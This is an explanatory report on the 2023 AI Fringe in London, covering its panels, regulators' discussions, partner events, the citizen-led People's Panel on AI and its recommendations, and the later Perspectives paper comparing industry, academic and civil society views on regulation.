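Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that speakers also discussed funding. In their view, a startup solving "the problems of wealthy men" could raise money far more easily than people developing more inclusive AI or using it to meet grassroots needs. If that is right, better training will not be enough to spread AI's benefits, because most newly trained people will still work on the products that investors choose to fund.

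### Thursday: democracy, law and open source

Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on social and human sciences, gave a keynote on democratic institutions and processes. She also joined a panel on protecting them, with Schaake, the Conservative peer Ed Vaizey, Andy Parsons of Adobe and Seyi Akiwowo, founder of Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse. The subject was pressing because Britain had to hold a general election by the end of January 2025.

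The panellists worked on different parts of the problem. Parsons's signed image records can help a voter check a suspicious photograph of a candidate, but they do not help a candidate who leaves politics because of abuse, which was closer to Akiwowo's work. The Perspectives paper describes another tool for voters, a browser plug-in under development that would let people check the source of what they read without anyone monitoring their browsing. Its weakness is that people have to install it, and those who already distrust what they read online are probably the most likely to do so.

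The day also included panels on engineering responsible AI and on fairness, bias and law. The Perspectives paper reports that Marion Oswald, the law professor, recommended laws for particular settings, such as a clear list of permitted uses of AI in the justice system and a body to oversee how police forces buy and use it. An officer could check the list before using a tool, instead of leaving a defendant to challenge its use in court later. But Parliament would have to keep the list up to date, which is hard when the tools change every few months.

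Four regulators discussed how they were handling AI under existing law. DRCF (2023) lists its chief executive, Kate Jones, with Will Hayter of the CMA, Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom, Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They talked about their joint work and a planned "AI and Digital Hub", where companies could get advice on questions that involve more than one regulator. For example, a bank's chatbot could give poor financial advice, mishandle personal data and mislead customers about fees, and a different regulator might deal with each problem.

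GitHub's Peter Cihon and OpenUK's Amanda Brock were listed for the fireside chat on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. According to OpenUK's notice, the chat would cover how open source had sped up research, its benefits and risks, and who should be liable for harm. Liability is difficult because a developer cannot take back a model once people have copied it. If a stranger removes the model's safeguards and uses it for fraud, holding the original developer liable could discourage open releases, but holding only the fraudster liable gives the developer little reason to test the model before release.

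### Friday: judging the Summit

By Friday, the countries at Bletchley Park had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The chair's statement from the UK Government describes it as an "initial mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks. The declaration recognised existing uses and harms of AI before discussing frontier models, which brought it somewhat closer to the position of the Summit's critics. The government had announced a plan for testing frontier models and a state-of-the-science report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

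Matt Clifford took part in the first of the three closing discussions that Connected by Data lists for Friday, with Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary. Kyle was the most likely of the three to criticise the Summit, since Clifford had helped to organise it and McLean worked for the government. He saw benefits in AI itself, and told the Telegraph around that time that it would have saved his mother from lung cancer. But news reports that month said Labour intended to force companies developing powerful AI to meet requirements, whereas the Summit had relied on voluntary commitments.

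Another panel included British and American officials and Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub. President Biden had issued a broad executive order on AI on Monday, and Vice President Kamala Harris had urged attention to near-term risks in a London speech that week. Bonyo had asked on Monday about the African lawyers who could not get into Britain. During the Summit, the UK had announced that it was helping to fund an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. The programme might pay for useful projects, but it would not by itself give African lawyers a say in the rules for systems built elsewhere.

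The best-documented discussion was between Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind. Melissa Heikkilä, who covered AI for MIT Technology Review, hosted it.

Ibrahim found the range of people in the conversation the most inspiring part of the Fringe and was glad that open discussion was making accountability more prominent. "This is our moment to deliver," she said, adding that the task needed every country, company and sector to work together. Bennett thought the general conversations and declarations "seem very positive", but wanted to know how to turn them into "hard legislation and laws" and ensure the capacity to carry them out. She advised starting with people and society, because it is easy to get absorbed in technology that is fun but does not solve their problems.

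They agreed that action should come next, but Bennett was much more specific about what it should be. A law would bind Google DeepMind whether or not its managers wanted to cooperate. Bennett's point about capacity matters as much, since a regulator with new powers but no engineers could not check what a company told it. Civil society groups later made a similar demand in the Perspectives paper, calling for an Act of Parliament that would create legal duties and let regulators obtain information about AI systems and enforce their decisions.

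On Thursday evening Neff had dinner with a group that included people from Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the investment firm Radical Ventures. They all agreed that the Summit and the Fringe showed how much work remained.

Bennett's call for legislation had no immediate success. Four days after the Fringe ended, the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, included a bill on automated vehicles but no general law on AI. The House of Commons science and technology committee was among those who criticised the omission.

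## What happened beyond the main stage, and how could the public take part or watch?

Partner organisations held their own events under the AI Fringe name, mostly elsewhere in London, and other groups ran separate meetings in the same week. Members of the public could go to many of these or watch the main programme online. Eleven people followed the programme more closely as members of the People's Panel on AI.

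### Partner events

Several partners held events about work. The Institute for the Future of Work and Warwick Business School ran a day of sessions called "Making the Future Work". Neff, who moderated the first session, says the audience included academics, policymakers, regional representatives, companies, civil society and workers interested in AI's effects on their jobs. The speakers were Philip McCann, who studies regional economies, the health economist Jolene Skordis, Sana Khareghani and Wilson Wong. They discussed how automated systems were already changing work, and Neff reports that the benefits were uneven and could worsen existing inequalities.

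Two days earlier, the British Academy and UCL Public Policy had held a panel on AI and "good work". Jack Stilgoe chaired it, and the panellists came from the Institute for the Future of Work, the Publishers Association, the accountancy firm PwC and the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The partner events on work gave the subject much more time, but partly with the same people, as Stilgoe, Neff, Wong and Khareghani also spoke in the main programme that week.

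Queen Mary University of London's event covered children's rights, which the main programme had mostly left out. David Leslie, a professor there who also worked at the Alan Turing Institute, called the neglect of AI's effects on children "a ticking timebomb", according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event putting Children’s rights and inequality* (2023). Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, who also gave a keynote at the British Library that day, said that computing power, skills and energy were concentrated in one part of the world and that the rest of the world lacked them. The event also launched eight workbooks to update the official guidance on AI ethics for the public sector.

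A panel at Science Gallery London, a public gallery belonging to King's College London, considered who should help to develop ethical frameworks for AI. The gallery's *Watch again* names the panellists as Rachel Coldicutt of the social enterprise Careful Trouble, Rachel Adams of the Kenya-based think tank Research ICT Africa, Jennifer Beroshi of Google DeepMind and Sanjay Modgil of King's. King's also advertised "Can AI Fix Climate Change?" at the gallery, with Gabrielle Samuel, and a panel on gender disparities in AI, to be chaired by Caitlin Bentley.

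The table gives the practical details of the best-documented events. Phoenix Court's *Responsible AI as part of the AI Fringe* (2023) describes the investment group's panel, which Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute led. DACS's *AI & Creativity* (2023) describes a panel on artists and writers whose work developers had used to train AI, often without permission or fair pay. Digital Science's *FuturePub London* covers an evening of short talks on AI and research.

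| Date (2023) | Event and host | Place | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October | FuturePub London; Digital Science, a research technology company | Bounce, a ping-pong club in Farringdon | Six five-minute talks, each with questions |
| 30 October | The Possibilities of AI and Good Work; British Academy and UCL Public Policy | British Academy, Carlton House Terrace | Free public panel, with recording |
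| 31 October | Responsible AI panel; Phoenix Court with Radical Ventures | London | Panel at noon |
| 1 November | Making the Future Work; Institute for the Future of Work with Warwick Business School | Venue unclear | Day of sessions |
| 1 November | Ethics in the Machine; Science Gallery London | Science Gallery London, Guy's Campus | Panel, with recording |
| 1 November | Hopes and Fears Lab; Kavli Centre and Accelerate Programme, both linked to Cambridge | Living Centre, London | Drop-in conversations with scientists, 10:00 to 16:00 |
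| 2 November | AI at a Turing Point; Queen Mary with the Alan Turing Institute, a parliamentary group on AI and the Big Innovation Centre | The Octagon, Queen Mary | Talks, with livestream and recording |
| 3 November | AI & Creativity; DACS, which manages artists' copyright | Knowledge Centre, British Library | Panel, 14:00 to 15:30, with recording |

The Fringe did not create all the events listed under its name. FuturePub was an existing series, and Digital Science thanked the Fringe for "featuring" its London evening and bringing in some new faces. Ethics in the Machine belonged to a longer Science Gallery season on AI and care. Listing such events probably helped them find an audience, but it also makes the Fringe seem to have brought about more events than it did.

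### How far "across the UK"?

The organisers described the Fringe as taking place in London and across the UK. In the opening speech, Donelan named Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. The evidence is clear only for Cambridge, with a qualification.

The Cambridge event was an earlier version of the Hopes and Fears Lab. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, invited people to board two double-decker buses on Parker's Piece, a park in the city centre. Visitors could name a topic, such as health or education, and talk to an AI researcher for 15 minutes inside an artist's cardboard "lab". The format suited people who would not ask a question in a lecture hall. Accelerate Programme's *The Hopes and Fears Lab* said there were "no silly questions" at the London version.

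But ai@cam scheduled the buses for the week before the Fringe, and in its notice it described only the London repeat as "an official part of the AI Fringe". There are no easily found records of events in Oxford, Bristol or Edinburgh. They may have taken place, since small local meetings often leave few records online, but the surviving records show a London event with a link to Cambridge. People elsewhere in the UK could watch the livestream.

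### Events run by others

The Citizens, a nonprofit journalism organisation, held its People's AI Summit on the day the Fringe opened. The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* presents the event as an "antidote" to the government's Summit and does not mention the Fringe. The People's AI Summit was much more confrontational than the Fringe. Its organisers wanted governments to break up AI monopolies, regulate for privacy and safety, oversee AI aggressively to prevent discrimination, and make platforms take emergency measures against election disinformation. They rejected having technology companies report to world leaders on voluntary commitments. The Fringe would have found it hard to agree on these demands with Google DeepMind as a partner.

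The AI and Society Forum is best understood as an independent event timed for the same week as the Fringe, although the phrase "other events" on its registration page could mean that the Forum was part of the Fringe. Coldicutt wrote beforehand that Promising Trouble, the sister organisation of Careful Industries, was producing the Forum because the Summit was unlikely to welcome challenge. It was for campaigners and "experts by experience" without big institutions behind them.

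The Forum met on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection in London, the venue given in Monckton Chambers' *AI and Society Forum event* (2023). In *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023), Coldicutt counted 150 people, 40 contributors and 18 sessions, on subjects such as AI at borders, labour organising and the flow of money through the technology industry. Connected by Data ran a workshop there on an alternative agenda for the Summit.

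Others thought the Summit might not take extreme risks seriously enough. London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* advertised an event by the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI company Conjecture at Wilton Hall, next to Bletchley Park. The notice expressed concern that politicians would get "bogged down in petty politics or virtue signalling" instead of facing the major risks of next-generation systems.

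Some people took part in more than one of these events. Marietje Schaake criticised the Summit in The Citizens' press release on Monday, attended it on Wednesday and spoke at the Fringe on Thursday. Coldicutt hosted the Forum on Tuesday and joined the Science Gallery panel the next day.

### Choosing the People's Panel

Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI, and Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public dialogue, facilitated it. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder. The Accelerate Programme and the Kavli Centre also contributed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an evaluation. The organisers put the project together in six weeks.

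*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) explains how the panel's members were chosen. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, wrote to people who had signed up to hear about such opportunities, and more than 490 expressed interest. The Foundation then drew a stratified random sample of 12, picking at random within limits that kept the group balanced. The panel had equal numbers of men and women, aged from 22 to 70, from towns and countryside across England. Its ethnic mix was broadly similar to the UK's. Some members could explain how AI worked, while others had never thought about it.

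Twelve people joined the first Zoom call on 25 October, but only 11 appear in the final list, probably because one person dropped out.

### Four days of listening and arguing

The members travelled to London on Tuesday. After the talks by Nick Clegg and Nigel Shadbolt, they spent an hour reflecting with help from Abeba Birhane, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation.

On Wednesday they tried generative AI. One group asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, and it named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year earlier. Davies reports that many members were surprised that such models had no "live" knowledge. They then talked to scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab, where some became more realistic about medical AI. One pointed out that a system trained on existing data cannot outdo a doctor where there is no data. A facilitator thought understanding the limits of AI made people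 more hopeful about it.

Thursday was about who should govern AI. The members watched recordings from the Summit's closing plenary, then questioned Katie Arthur from the government's technology department, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic group Luminate, Stilgoe, and Abigail Gilbert. In the evening the members wrote "postcards" from a version of 2028 in which AI had gone well, describing benefits such as personalised education, fewer hours in front of screens and more independence for people with limited mobility.

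On Friday morning they agreed their recommendations, and at 13:30 they presented them at Friends House, a Quaker building near the British Library, to an audience in the room and online. The numbers below follow the full list in the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper. (The paper's main text calls awareness raising number 4, but it is third in the list.)

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, and works with the global south.
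2. A UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, advised by roundtables of experts, companies and civil society.
3. Awareness raising about AI's risks and opportunities, from the classroom to the workplace.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers could help to fund.
5. A continued national conversation, including keeping the People's Panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
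7. Transparency at all times from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The last and most inventive idea is for a company to keep a tamper-proof record of what its system did. The record would stay private to protect the company's intellectual property, but investigators could open it if something went wrong. The comparison with aircraft is weaker on one point, because a plane crash is obvious. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their pensions, somebody first has to notice, and then needs the legal power to demand the record.

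The members also discussed "red lines", and *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) lists several, including a ban on AI replacing people in critical roles such as judges and jurors. When they reviewed the Fringe and the Summit, they wanted to hear more about current harms, particularly from social media, and about the power of technologists. They also asked for practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

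### What 11 people can show

A panel of this size cannot measure public opinion. Even a random sample of 11 would have a margin of error of around 30 percentage points, and these members had joined a list and then volunteered to spend four days on AI. None came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The Perspectives paper accepts that no one group can speak for the whole public and that the members did not agree on everything.

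It can show that people with little knowledge of AI can follow the debate and contribute to it after a few days. At an online meeting in March 2024, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that surveys capture the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation is better for complicated questions with trade-offs. Connected by Data (2024) also reports that Henrietta Hopkins, who ran the deliberation, had worried that six weeks was too little time to prepare it properly, but afterwards wanted to use "lightning deliberation" in other work.

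One reason for caution about recommendations 2 and 5 is that the Panel's organiser, Connected by Data, already campaigned for giving citizens more say. That does not make the advice wrong, and most people who had just spent an absorbing week being listened to would probably want more of it. But a second panel with a different organiser and different experts would be a better test than more praise for this one.

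On the Thursday, before the Panel's members had agreed any recommendations, the independent evaluator said the "highly ambitious project" was pushing the boundaries of public deliberation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which funded the evaluation, also sat on the Panel's advisory group, as did Milltown Partners. Connected by Data says the Panel cost relatively little but does not give a figure.

Official interest seems to have been modest. A civil servant took part on Thursday, and people from techUK, Mozilla, Google and the Ada Lovelace Institute responded to the presentation on Friday. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members, "we haven't heard enough from the people". Connected by Data mentions no formal government reply in its follow-up accounts up to March 2024. At the March meeting, getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously was still listed as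 a challenge.

The fifth recommendation had some effect. techUK (2023) gave the Panel a half-hour session near the start of its Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December, where two members, Janet and Sharif, presented the recommendations. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), members kept meeting monthly on Zoom, and Janet also spoke at a school conference in Truro. The organisers had not planned for any of this, but they promised to support it until the end of March 2024 and appealed for sponsors to help it continue.

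### Watching the main programme

People who could not get to the British Library could watch online. Before the event, the DRCF said all sessions would be livestreamed and available on the AI Fringe's YouTube channel, and it later linked to a recording of its own panel.

Smith's page linking to recordings from the whole week is still online, although some of the videos may no longer be available. Recordings of several partner events are on their hosts' own sites, so anyone who wants to watch the whole week would need to look in more than one place. The organisers also recorded the second Fringe in June 2024, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024).

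There appear to be no published attendance or viewing figures for the main programme. The Perspectives paper cites the "success of AI Fringe" in its industry section as evidence that the public wants to discuss AI, but gives no numbers. The clearest figure for a single event comes from FuturePub, where Digital Science issued all 250 tickets and about 180 people came. More than a quarter of ticket holders did not attend, so even a registration total for the British Library would overstate the audience in the room. A total also would not show how many attendees already worked in AI.

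### The Perspectives paper

The partners published *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* on 26 February 2024. It has separate sections for academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel, and its editors came from Responsible AI UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Faculty, Connected by Data and Milltown Partners.

The editors used different sources. Responsible AI UK used contributions to the Fringe, roundtables, interviews and written submissions from academics. Faculty drew on discussions among industry partners and on what people had said at the Fringe. Its section does not list the companies that took part, although the civil society section names its six contributors. Connected by Data edited the Panel's section from the Panel's deliberations.

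The first three sections each report a consensus within one group, and the foreword warns readers not to attribute that consensus to any single organisation. Reporting a consensus makes the paper easier to read but hides the arguments within each group, so a reader cannot tell, for instance, whether Google DeepMind and a small startup wanted the same rules.

The groups agreed on more about regulation than their public reputations might suggest. None of them wanted the government to leave AI alone. Industry asked regulators to take the lead instead of leaving companies to judge for themselves. Industry and civil society both called for regulators to have enough resources and authority, and both favoured international standards and some way for people to complain or seek redress.

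They disagreed about whether this needed new law. Industry broadly supported the government's plan to extend the work of existing regulators, perhaps with a special unit for uses of AI that span several sectors. Civil society wanted an Act of Parliament and a separate bill on AI at work. One member of the Panel asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" The Panel's members also asked why the UK was not developing stronger binding rules when the European Union was.

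If a company sold software for sorting job applications, industry would have the existing equality and data protection regulators apply their rules to it, with clearer guidance. Civil society would give the company new legal duties and require the government to consult workers about such systems. The Panel would want to know the penalty for breaking the rules.

Industry and the Panel also differed on the role of education. Industry thought that people who understood AI could make their own choices, so the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation. The Panel wanted both education and binding law. The Panel's position is stronger, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them cannot make an informed choice about it.

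The groups also had different priorities for data. Industry wanted the government to create high-quality open datasets for training AI, with protections for privacy and copyright, and named the NHS and the BBC as holders of valuable material. Academics wanted developers to prioritise data that people had knowingly agreed to share. Civil society warned that the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would let companies use data for AI research under weaker controls. A hospital scan could help train a diagnostic tool under any of these approaches, but the patient would have much more control over its use under the academics' approach.
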